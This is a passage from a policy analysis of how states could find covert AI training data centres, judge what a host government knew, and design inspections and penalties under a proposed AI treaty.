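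A large site's cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. A site with 10,000 chips typically has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Such a site could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. Smaller sites can use the kind of equipment found on hospitals and hotels, so the images are much less help in finding them.

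*How to Catch a GPU* reports a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The results for large sites are encouraging, but they come from one small study, and the paper does not report how often the program flagged ordinary buildings. Clymer could also test the program only on sites whose locations were already known, and deliberately hidden sites may be harder to recognise.

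*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, is more doubtful about searching from scratch. Even very large data centres can look too generic to find unless the analyst already knows where to look, and the study considers automatic detection still mostly an idea. Other researchers tend to use images to check a list they already have. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) took addresses from commercial records and used images to confirm the buildings, and it warns that the newest ones may not yet appear in the images.

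Once somebody has found a site, images give a reasonable idea of its size. Epoch AI counts the fans and cooling units outside, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that figure to estimate the power supply and the number of chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the real cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. For Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, the method gave between 200 and 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. Under the draft agreement, registration starts at 16 H100s, so an error of this size would hardly matter for a site with somewhere between 5,000 and 20,000 chips.

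Colossus also shows how images can expose a false or incomplete declaration. The local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs had shown 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. Outsiders could prove this breach because they knew from a permit how many turbines to expect. They could also fly over the site, which a hostile host would not allow, although FAS thinks satellite images would have been good enough.

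Images reveal very little about how a data centre is used. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. The user can be uncertain even when nobody is hiding the site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers, but labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

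Infrared images can show whether a site is running, because its cooling equipment and substations give off heat. SatVu, which sells such images, published one of a large bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The machines there are useless for training AI models, but an analyst could not tell that from their heat alone.

### Suppliers, insiders and intelligence services

A developer who fills a warehouse with chips also has to buy transformers, chillers and network equipment, and may have to borrow money. These transactions can reveal a site's existence and approximate size before it opens. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes monitoring key points in the AI supply chain for signs that someone is preparing a large training run. "AML" refers to anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to report suspicious payments.

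Many lawful projects would also look suspicious. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, found more than 500 planned data centres in the United States and calls them "famously secretive". According to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, Meta operated behind a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Companies have ordinary reasons to do this, such as keeping their plans from competitors, so a shell company alone is weak evidence of a covert site.

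Employees are among the few sources who can say what the chips are computing. A programme that protects and rewards whistleblowers needs no new technology, but its success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. If each of 100 people at a site had an independent 1 per cent chance of talking, the chance that at least one would talk is 63 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a host that punishes informants would lower the chances, but small sites are harder to find through people, as well as from space, because fewer people know about them.

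Intelligence services can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computer networks, so they might learn where a site is and what it is for without the host's permission. Israel obtained photographs from inside Syria's reactor this way, but only about six years after construction began. Such evidence is hard to use in public because other governments cannot easily check it and publishing it may expose the source.

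### What verification could add

Two long reports from 2025 examine how states could check compliance with AI rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors, separates checking what happens at declared data centres from making sure that there are no hidden ones. The report describes six layers of verification:

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
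|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Record what each chip does | Hard to secure; some existing chips may need replacing |
| Devices on the network | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Strong versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Check whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems |
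| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Gathers evidence from people, computers and communications | Other states find the evidence hard to verify |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and that several together would compensate for each other's faults. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements. But the hardware layers depend on knowing where the chips are, because somebody has to install the devices and read the results. The three layers that rely on people are better suited to finding an undeclared site. They are also closest to ready, while most of the hardware still needs development and testing.

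The other report is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues on an Oxford-led team. It concludes that states can use their own satellites and spies to track another country's investment in computing and power in broad terms, but cannot reliably learn the details of what it computes. The team thinks states cannot verify rules on the computations inside data centres today, but could after about five years of serious work on monitoring equipment and on a data centre that both sides trust.

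Both reports are more optimistic about hosts that cooperate than about hosts that refuse. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already drawn this distinction by sorting ten methods according to whether they need little or no access to the suspected country, its permission, or special rules about hardware. In a haven outside any agreement, investigators would have to rely mostly on methods that need little or no access, which would give them better evidence about buildings than about training runs.

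### Tracking chips instead of hunting for buildings

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that searching for hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as limits on computing get lower. A smaller forbidden run can fit in a smaller building, and there are many more small buildings to check. Even at today's sizes, the paper cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

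The alternative is to track every new AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre. Because so few companies make the chips and their main components, inspectors could start with a handful of factories. A falling threshold matters much less here, since each chip has its own record however many others it is installed with. If tracking worked perfectly, members of an agreement would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

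The case for tracking chips is stronger if developers can spread training over several sites. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. Each building would then be smaller and harder to find, and finding one would reveal only part of the project. But the project would still need at least as many chips, so a complete chip register would show at least as many missing. More sites would also mean more landlords and staff who might disclose the project.

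Tracking would miss the chips already in circulation, including the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably taken into China. A chip could also go missing after its last inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that current chips are secure enough to report their own location reliably, so inspectors would have to recount them in person for some years.

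Missing chips are better evidence of an undeclared site than an unexplained building is. If inspectors can find only 12,000 of the 20,000 chips that a host's data centres received, somebody has to account for the other 8,000. An accuser who points to an unexplained building first has to show that it contains chips.

### Why most flagged sites may be innocent

Covert sites are probably rare, so even a fairly accurate test could flag mostly innocent sites. Suppose a region has 1,000 large electricity users that nobody can explain, and 5 of them are covert AI sites. A test that catches 80 per cent of covert sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would flag 4 covert sites and about 50 innocent ones, so a flagged site would have only about a 7 per cent chance of being covert.

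A second test of the same quality helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Investigators apply it only to the sites that the first test flagged:

| Tests passed (illustrative) | Covert sites still flagged | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| One | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Two, independent | 3.2 | 2.5 | 56% |
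| Three, independent | 2.6 | 0.1 | 95% |
| Two, with half the false alarms shared | 3.2 | 26 | 11% |

The last row shows the result when both tests make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the first test's 50 false alarms are bitcoin mines, and the second test flags all of them again. The chance that a flagged site is covert then rises only to 11 per cent. Electricity records and infrared images could easily share mistakes in this way, because both measure a site's power use. Chip records or an informant's account would be a better second test.

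Each extra test also wrongly rules out some covert sites. After three tests, investigators would be fairly sure of every site still on the list but would have missed almost half of the covert ones.

This is often a good trade for deterrence. Suppose a host has 20 large unexplained electricity users, all of them lawful. The single test has a 64 per cent chance of flagging at least one, rising to 93 per cent if the host also shelters a covert site. If an accuser punished every flag, sheltering the site would therefore raise the host's risk of punishment by only 29 percentage points. If the accuser waited until two independent tests had flagged the same site, the risk would be 5 per cent for an honest host and 66 per cent for one sheltering a covert site, a difference of 61 points. This would roughly double the host's incentive to comply, although more guilty hosts would escape.

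A flag can still justify a question or a request for an inspection, which harms an innocent host much less than sanctions would. How much doubt to accept before going further is a political choice. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American and Soviet negotiators faced the same choice in 1963, when seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The two governments never agreed on how many inspections would be enough, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

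### Finding the site in time

An accuser that finds a site before the chips arrive can try to stop the delivery. If it finds the site during training, it can press the host to cut the power. Once training has ended and the developer has copied the model, it is too late to prevent that model, but the evidence can still support punishment and may help stop the training of a second one.

Investigators have the most time to find a data centre while it is being built. According to the FAS study, it usually takes between 18 and 30 months to go from first plans to opening. The study used satellite images to follow one project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Workers had cleared ground there by May 2024, five months before the company announced the project. In April 2025 the company declared the steel structures complete, although images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.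 The roof was still taking shape in November 2025. Investigators who relied on company announcements would have learned of the project late and then misjudged its progress. But few people could have guessed the site's purpose from the clearings visible in May 2024.

With a new picture every three months, an analyst would get about six chances to notice an 18-month building project. A month-long training run at an existing site would coincide with a picture only about a third of the time. Infrared images might help show when a new site starts running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises this service to investors, but that is a vendor's claim, and FAS lists infrared imagery as a subject for further research.

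The company in the opening example leased an existing warehouse, so there would be little visible construction. The chip order and the new power connection would be the best early signs, and both would be in records that the host or its trading partners could check. A lawful data centre that switches to a forbidden run gives no such warning. Only monitoring inside the building is likely to catch that in time, so the host would have to let monitors in before anyone had reason for suspicion.

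## Establishing what the host state knew

Suppose investigators find ten thousand unregistered H100s in a warehouse. The chips show that somebody broke the registration rule, but not whether the host government ran the site, sheltered it or knew nothing about it. If an accuser punishes the host in all three cases, a government gains little by being honest.

### Four grades of responsibility

| Grade | What the government did | Evidence for it | Explanation to rule out |
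|---|---|---|---|
| State-run | Ordered, funded or directed the work | Military guards, staff on the public payroll, chips bought by a ministry | A state company let the building without knowing its use |
| Knowingly sheltered | Knew of the site and let it continue | Waived permits, a share of the profits, a tip-off before an inspection | Ordinary incentives for investors |
| Negligently missed | Failed to find what reasonable care would have found | Permits and a large power contract that nobody compared | The papers described a lawful data centre |
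| Beyond its capacity | Could not find or close the site | No control of the area, a failed raid, requests for help | A claim of weakness that hides consent |

A government can know about a building without knowing that it holds AI chips, and can know about the chips without knowing what they compute. A planning permit and a contract for 13 megawatts show that officials knew of a building with a large electricity supply. Customs papers listing AI servers show that they also knew of the chips. To prove that officials knew of a forbidden training run, an accuser would usually need a witness, an intercepted message or a report from the operator.

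Ownership can mislead too. In many countries the state owns the electricity company and much of the land, so a state body's signature on a lease may be weak evidence of what the government knew. A sovereign wealth fund can own a fifth of a data-centre company without choosing its tenants. It matters more who could give the operator orders, who paid for the chips and who will receive the finished model.

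Officials may also hide things from each other. A provincial governor might take a bribe to approve the warehouse. International law generally treats his official acts as the state's, even when he disobeys instructions, but the leaders in the capital who would feel a foreign threat may not know about the warehouse. Threatening them helps only if it makes them supervise their governors.

Outsiders may never learn what a country's leaders knew, as with bin Laden's years in Pakistan. In *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, a Council on Foreign Relations study, Levi (2008) expected the same difficulty with nuclear material. Even if American scientists could trace a terrorist bomb perfectly to its source, he thought it "extraordinarily unlikely" that the United States could be certain whether the source country's leaders had authorised the transfer. Timing might offer a clue, since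 a deliberate transfer is more likely during a crisis.

### What a warning can show

An accuser can partly solve this problem by sending the government the site's location and the reasons for suspicion. From that date, the government can no longer claim that it did not know about the site. Its response is also evidence about what it was doing before.

A government that didn't know about the site has little reason to protect it and will probably send someone to look. One that cannot reach the site can ask for help, and the accuser can test its sincerity by offering help. A government that runs or shelters the site will tend to stall, or to admit inspectors only after the operator has had time to remove evidence.

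An example with invented numbers shows how much the government's response to a request for inspection can reveal. Suppose the accuser thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the government runs or shelters the site, and that 10 per cent of such governments would admit inspectors promptly, compared with 70 per cent of the others. If the government admits them, the chance that it is guilty falls to 9 per cent. If it refuses, the chance rises to 67 per cent. One refusal in three would therefore come from a government that neither runs nor shelters the site but refuses for another reason, perhaps to protect military secrets in the building.

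The accuser could then offer inspectors from a neutral country. If half of the remaining innocent governments accept and only a tenth of the guilty ones do, 78 per cent of those that still refuse are guilty. But each offer takes time, and the warning may expose an informant. It also alerts the developer, which is the host government itself if the site is state-run.

A slow response is harder to interpret. Russia detained the alleged REvil members six months after Biden asked Putin to act, a delay that could reflect a long investigation or a wait for the right diplomatic moment. An accuser's warning should therefore state a demand and a deadline that both sides can check, such as "Admit inspectors by Thursday."

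### What international law requires of a host

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. International courts treat many of them as binding customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. This covers a computing site that the state runs, even if a company serves as a front.

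Courts have set a high standard for proving state control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' own abuses, because that would have required proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. So a government that subsidises a data centre is not automatically responsible for what the tenants train there.

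Under Article 16, a state that helps another state break the law is responsible if it acts "with knowledge of the circumstances" and if the act would also be unlawful had the helper done it itself. If two countries had joined a treaty limiting training, and one secretly ran a forbidden job in the other's data centre, Article 16 could apply to the host. It would not apply if the host had never joined the treaty, or if the developer was a private company acting for itself. The text leaves open whether a government that deliberately avoids asking has "knowledge".

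The *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 is more useful for private sites. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still found Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The Court held that every state has a duty not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states.

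The Court refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled the waters. But a state's control of its territory makes it hard for a victim to get direct proof, so the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the conclusion left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and naval experts found that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines there.

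By this reasoning, it is easier to prove that a government knew about covert computing if it licenses every large power connection and checks every shipment of servers than if it keeps no records. A host that fears being found out therefore has a reason to avoid such licensing and checks.

The judgment also limits what an accuser may do to collect proof. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission. Britain argued that it needed to secure the evidence, but the Court ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. A foreign government that broke into a suspected data centre to copy its logs could expect a similar ruling.

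In later judgments, the Court clarified how hard a government must try. In a 2007 case about the Bosnian genocide, it said that states must use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide, whether or not those means succeed. The duty begins when a state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. In a 2005 case, the Court refused to treat Zaire's inaction against rebels in a remote border region as "tolerating" them, since neither Zaire nor Uganda had been able to stop them. A government that cannot reach a site therefore has some protection. The US Commerce Department's threat against countries that "tolerate evasion" would be clearer if it made the same allowance.

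Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend to computer networks. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with computers. Their successors said in 2021 that a state that has been warned should take reasonable steps within its means, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by independent legal experts, treats due diligence as a binding rule and applies it to harm a state should have known about. Britain, among others, doubts that such a binding rule exists yet.

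Two Security Council resolutions bind every UN member, but they cover narrower subjects and neither mentions computing. Resolution 1373, from September 2001, requires states to deny safe haven to people who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts. Resolution 1540, from 2004, forbids states to support private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to adopt and enforce effective laws against such groups. The resolutions would matter if the tenant were a terrorist organisation or were using the chips to design a biological weapon.

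The most contested standard is the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state attacked by an armed group may use force against that group in another country if that country's government will not or cannot stop it. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent. Several allies have accepted the doctrine, but Mexico, Brazil and other states have objected. Even its supporters limit it to cases where an armed attack has happened or is imminent, so it does not cover a training run.

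None of these rules would clearly apply today to a private company that trains a large model in a country bound by no treaty on training. The company violates no other state's rights, so the host has no wrongful act to assist or tolerate. An accuser could appeal to the general duty to prevent serious harm across borders, which courts developed in cases about pollution. But the International Law Commission's articles on that duty cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, and governments disagree about whether a training run is dangerous.

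The accuser can still stop selling chips to the host state without a finding of illegality, as long as it has not promised to sell them. But it lacks a legal basis for measures that would otherwise be unlawful, and an argument that might persuade countries with no stake in the dispute. The Security Council could supply both by adopting a resolution on covert computing modelled on Resolution 1540. Such a resolution would bind even states that had refused to sign a treaty, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

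### Whether to punish a government for not looking

Negligence is the hardest grade to judge. In *The New Deterrence* (Washington Examiner, 2008), Elbridge Colby, who had worked on an American commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, argued for punishing it. He approved of the Bush administration's threat against anyone "enabling" terrorists to use such weapons, which he read as covering complicity and "perhaps even negligence". Joe Biden, then a senator, had proposed a narrower test in 2007, under which a country would answer for "willfully neglecting" to secure its nuclear material.

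In a longer essay for the Hoover Institution, Colby argued that the people best placed to prevent a catastrophe should bear part of the risk of it. Some ordinary laws already work this way. Some American states hold party hosts liable when a drunken guest causes a road accident, and a company that uses explosives usually has to pay for the damage even if it was careful. In medieval times, English law could hold a whole community responsible for a robbery on its land because the community had "kept negligent guard". Colby thought that rulers who cannot police everything themselves have always had to make others help.

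Colby would limit the policy to catastrophic attacks and to cases of gross negligence. He illustrated gross negligence with the Texas penal code's definition of criminal negligence, which is failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that departs grossly from ordinary care. Governments would have to receive clear notice beforehand, and retaliation need not be violent. A training run that has harmed nobody is very different from a catastrophic attack, so his argument applies to computing only if governments accept that some models could cause a catastrophe.

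Levi argued that threatening to retaliate against states for lax nuclear security would make nuclear terrorism more likely. Russia and Pakistan already had reason to fear a bomb in Moscow or Islamabad, so an American threat would add little to their motivation, and military retaliation against Russia was implausible. But the threat would discourage both governments from letting foreign experts into their nuclear facilities, because what the experts learned could later help trace a bomb back to them.

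Levi's most important objection is that the threat of punishment for negligence gives a government reason to hide a loss. A government that discovers some plutonium is missing may be able to recover it by asking other countries for help at once. But if it expects to be punished, its best chance of escaping is to say nothing and hope that nobody traces the material. Levi therefore wanted the United States and its allies to promise not to punish a government that reported a theft. The allies had to be included because Russia might still keep quiet if the United States had ruled out punishment but France had not.

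Levi made an exception for North Korea, whose leaders might deliberately sell nuclear material. He argued that the United States should threaten to retaliate after an attack with North Korean material whether or not the leaders had approved the transfer. If retaliation required proof of intent, they could always claim that someone had stolen the material. Levi also thought American investigators could probably trace North Korean material, so the regime would gain less by concealing a loss.

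That exception suggests how to apply his argument to data centres. Suppose a government finds a covert site that has already finished its training run. Ignoring its other motives, the government gains by reporting the site only if the share of the full penalty it would still suffer is smaller than the chance that outsiders would discover the site anyway. If outsiders would find 90 per cent of such sites, reducing the penalty by just over 10 per cent is enough. If they would find 25 per cent, the reduction has to be more than three-quarters. Outsiders are unlikely to find most small data centres, so the host is closer to Pakistan, as Levi describes it, than to North Korea.

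In another respect, Colby's argument is stronger for computing than for nuclear weapons. Pakistan fears a stolen bomb, but a host may see no danger to itself in a foreign company's training run and might never investigate it without outside pressure. A threat could therefore add more to the host's motivation than Levi expected in the nuclear case.

An accuser can keep most of the benefit of both arguments by punishing a host only for neglecting specific duties, such as keeping a register, checking its largest electricity users against it, and answering warnings on time. A host that had done these things would not be punished for a warehouse it missed, or for one it found and reported, even if the developer had already copied the model abroad.

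Levi considered a similar rule that would punish only a failure to report a theft, but rejected it because outsiders could rarely prove that capable officials had known of the loss. A dated warning from abroad reduces this problem because the accuser knows exactly what the government was told. It does not help with sites that nobody outside has found, and for those, governments would have to rely mainly on the promise of immunity. Levi's approach does not excuse carelessness altogether. He suggested making military sales to Pakistan depend on its nuclear security, and governments could likewise make chip sales depend on a working register.

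### The procedure in the draft agreement

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections, but it does not assess the legal and sovereignty problems that such inspections raise. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets out a fairly complete inspection procedure.

A member that suspects another first notifies it of the concern. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the accuser is not satisfied with the explanation, it can request a challenge inspection, which requires "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. The Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, can ask for more information, approve the inspection or drop the matter. It can also propose an inspection without a request.

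Approval of a challenge inspection requires consensus. The host then has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors, who are drawn from lists that the treaty's technical body maintains. A member can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

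If the accuser waits the full five days and the Council decides immediately, inspectors arrive after six. By then the company in the opening example, with 10,000 H100s, could have performed 2 × 10^24 operations, twice what the draft permits. The draft doesn't seem to prevent an accuser from asking for an inspection straight away, but it sets no deadline for the Council's decision, so the delay could be much longer.

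The search at the gate would work well for chips but badly for models. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers weighing around 160 tonnes in total, too much to remove unnoticed in a day. But the operator could send a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit internet connection in about 13 minutes. The draft would be stronger if it required the operator to disconnect the site and preserve its records as soon as the Council called for an inspection.

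Inspectors would still learn little about the government from those records. The evidence of what officials knew is mostly in planning offices, customs files and the electricity company's contracts, but the challenge provision gives access only to the suspected site. Inspectors who oversee the initial registration of chips are entitled to see relevant records. Extending that right to challenge inspections would let inspectors investigate the host state as well as the tenant.

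The draft also presumes that unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, so an accuser need not prove what the developer intended. The draft has no corresponding rule about what the host state knew. A rebuttable presumption could fill the gap, for instance that a government knew of any site it failed to examine within a week of being warned about it.

The weakest point is the veto, which would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory or in a friendly country, with no other member able to overrule it. Scher and colleagues defend giving the two this power because no agreement could work without both, and either could turn inspectors away anyway. A veto would also give the other side some information. But the arrangement would not protect a smaller country that suspected China or one of its partners, and a country accused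 by both powers would have nobody neutral to hear its defence. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to the United States and China, which would do little to reassure a host worried about spying.

The limit of 20 inspections matters less if investigators filter their evidence first. In the earlier example, a single test flagged about 54 sites in one region. If they were all in one country, 20 inspections would cover only 37 per cent of them. Two independent tests reduced the list to about six, and inspectors could visit all of those. However, the limit is the same for every country, so a large country gets much less scrutiny per data centre.

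The procedure does not apply to states outside the agreement, since a treaty cannot bind a country that has not consented to it. The Council may ask such a state for information but has no right to enter a building there. As a last resort, the draft allows members to take "protective actions", possibly including force, against these states. It provides few options between requesting information and coercion.

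Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip industry. As an intermediate step, a country that did not want to join an AI treaty could likewise accept inspections in return for chips.

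### How inspections have worked elsewhere

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today and as having the strongest precedent of any method for verifying an AI agreement, but notes that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The precedents are much stronger for routine inspections than for those prompted by an accusation.

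| | Nuclear special inspection | Chemical challenge inspection | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The IAEA | Any member | Any member or the Council |
| Who can stop it beforehand | The host, by withholding agreement | Three-quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | Any Council member |
| Deadline for access | None fixed | 108 hours after inspectors enter the country | 24 hours after approval |
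| Use | Very rare | None in the first 25 years | Not in force |

The draft allows a veto, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 governments on the Executive Council vote against it, so an accused country cannot stop one with the help of a few allies. The United States and China both joined on these terms in 1997, which suggests that they might accept a similar rule for AI if they wanted an agreement enough.

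Yet no government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century, despite several public accusations of cheating. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. It may also expect the accused state to request an inspection in return. Governments have generally preferred to ask questions in private. The right to inspect may still have deterred some cheating, but we can't tell how much from the record.

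The IAEA's best-known special inspection request went to North Korea. In 1992 the agency's samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. A count of chips might similarly reveal that some were missing. American satellite images pointed to two sites that seemed to hold waste from the plutonium separation. The agency asked to inspect the sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

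On 1 April, less than two months after the request, the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its obligations. The refusal and the samples were enough for that finding, even though the inspectors had not got inside. But the Security Council only urged North Korea to reconsider, and a 1994 agreement with the United States postponed the inspection for years. It never took place. The procedure established responsibility quickly, but governments still had to choose between punishment and a deal, as they later would over Syria's reactor.

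Syria shows how a host can spoil the evidence. After Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, Syria cleared the site and put up a new building. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found traces of processed uranium. Syria then refused further access. The agency never invoked its right to a special inspection, and its board did not find Syria in breach until June 2011, almost four years after the bombing. A data centre's operator could destroy the evidence of a training run far faster than Syria cleared the site.

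Romania's case ended better. In 1992 its new government invited the IAEA to carry out a special inspection and revealed that the previous regime had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium. The IAEA's board reported this to the Security Council for information only and sought no penalty. Confessing was easier for Romania because the regime responsible had already fallen, but the case shows that a government can report a violation without being punished for it.

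Routine inspections avoid much of this difficulty. Under the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, according to Scher and colleagues, and a visit did not imply an accusation. An AI agreement could turn its limit of 20 challenge inspections into an annual quota, with some sites picked at random and other members choosing the rest without giving reasons. Members could then check a suspicious warehouse without exposing an informant, and a government that refused visits everyone else accepted would find it harder to blame a hostile neighbour.

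## Choosing a penalty and checking it against the host's gains

A government that shelters a data centre weighs what it gains from the tenant against what it might lose if another country punishes it. An accuser should make the same comparison before it announces a threat. A mild penalty that the host is fairly sure to suffer may outweigh those gains even when a severe but unlikely one does not.

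### When refusing is the better choice

The sum needs five quantities, for which the values here are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | What the host gains by sheltering the site | $2 billion |
| L | What the host loses if another country punishes it | $20 billion |
| h | Chance of punishment if it shelters the site: chance of proof × chance that the accuser then follows through | 50% × 40% = 20% |
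| f | Chance of punishment even though it complied | 2% |
| k | Cost of policing its territory for such sites | $1 billion |

Refusing is the better choice when the extra loss the host can expect from sheltering the site exceeds what it would gain plus the cost of policing:

(h − f) × L > B + k

This is the earlier formula with h for p, f for q and L for C, except that h now has two parts. The host has to believe both that the accuser can prove its case and that the accuser will then act.

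With the values in the table, the left side comes to $3.6 billion and the right side to $3 billion, so the host refuses. Any one of three changes reverses the result:

| Change | (h − f) × L | B + k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 billion | $3 billion | Refuses |
| Follow-through falls to 10% | $0.6 billion | $3 billion | Hosts |
| f rises to 12% | $1.6 billion | $3 billion | Hosts |
| k rises to $2 billion | $3.6 billion | $4 billion | Hosts |

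The tipping points are much closer than these changes suggest. The host would switch if follow-through fell below 34 per cent, f rose above 5 per cent or policing cost more than $1.6 billion. Nobody could estimate these values precisely enough to be confident how a real government near these thresholds would act.

An accuser could try to fix a failing threat by raising the penalty, but with follow-through at 10 per cent, L would have to exceed $100 billion. Governments also tend to be less willing to impose bigger penalties. Suppose a military strike would cost the host $50 billion but the accuser has only a 5 per cent chance of following through. With the same chance of proof, that threat gives the host an incentive of just $0.25 billion to refuse, which is too little to deter it. A cut in chip supplies that costs the host $10 billion, with follow-through of 70 per cent, gives it an incentive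 of $3.3 billion, which is enough.

A gain of $2 billion is a high estimate for a small haven. The company in the opening example, with 10,000 chips drawing 13 megawatts, would spend about $9 million a year on electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even with rent and taxes, the host might gain only $50 million. Policing would then account for nearly all of the right side of the formula, and follow-through of 15 per cent would be enough. For hosts like this, the accuser may achieve more by helping to pay for inspectors than by increasing the penalty. Policing is also the heaviest burden, relative to what the government can manage, in the weak regimes that yielded least readily to Israel.

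### What the sum leaves out

The formula treats the host as a single decision-maker who receives all the gains and bears all the losses. But a minister who takes a $5 million bribe to approve a warehouse weighs it against his own risk of prison or dismissal, while everyone else bears the $20 billion loss. Travel bans and frozen bank accounts might influence him more than a threat to the national economy.

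Prestige also makes it harder for a host to give way. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, point out that India and the European Commission both present domestic data centres as part of their sovereignty. A government that has told voters the same thing would find it embarrassing to close one on foreign orders. A host may give way for fear of losing an ally's protection, or hold out because a rival of the accuser offers to cover its losses, as Pakistan partly did for the Taliban by continuing military aid.

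The most troubling omission is that the finished model might protect the host. If it were good enough at finding flaws in other countries' computer networks, the accuser might hesitate to punish whoever controlled it. Pakistan's nuclear weapons had a similar effect on American policy in the 1990s. Suppose the accuser has a 40 per cent chance of following through during training and a 10 per cent chance afterwards. A host that can stall until training ends faces the second row of the table instead of the first. This would apply only if the host got a copy of the model and the model were that powerful. Few models would be, but those few are the ones that limits on training are meant to prevent.

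### Penalties from mild to severe

No single penalty is quick, reversible, cheap for the punisher and harmless to lawful users. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Penalty | Speed | Can the punisher undo it? | Cost to the punisher | Harm to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chip sales and servicing | Months or years | Yes, by resuming them | Lost sales, perhaps to rivals | Grows slowly across the host's industry |
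| Legal orders to foreign operators | Hours or days | Yes | Lost business and trust for its own companies | Small if the order names one customer |
| Sanctions | Weeks to years | Mostly | Lost trade and much diplomatic effort | Wide, including people who have nothing to do with computing |
| Sabotage | Long preparation, then minutes | Partly, depending on what breaks | Retaliation, and a method that may not work twice | Large if other customers share the site |
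| Military strike | Hours or days after the order | No | Retaliation, possibly war | Very large, with possible deaths |

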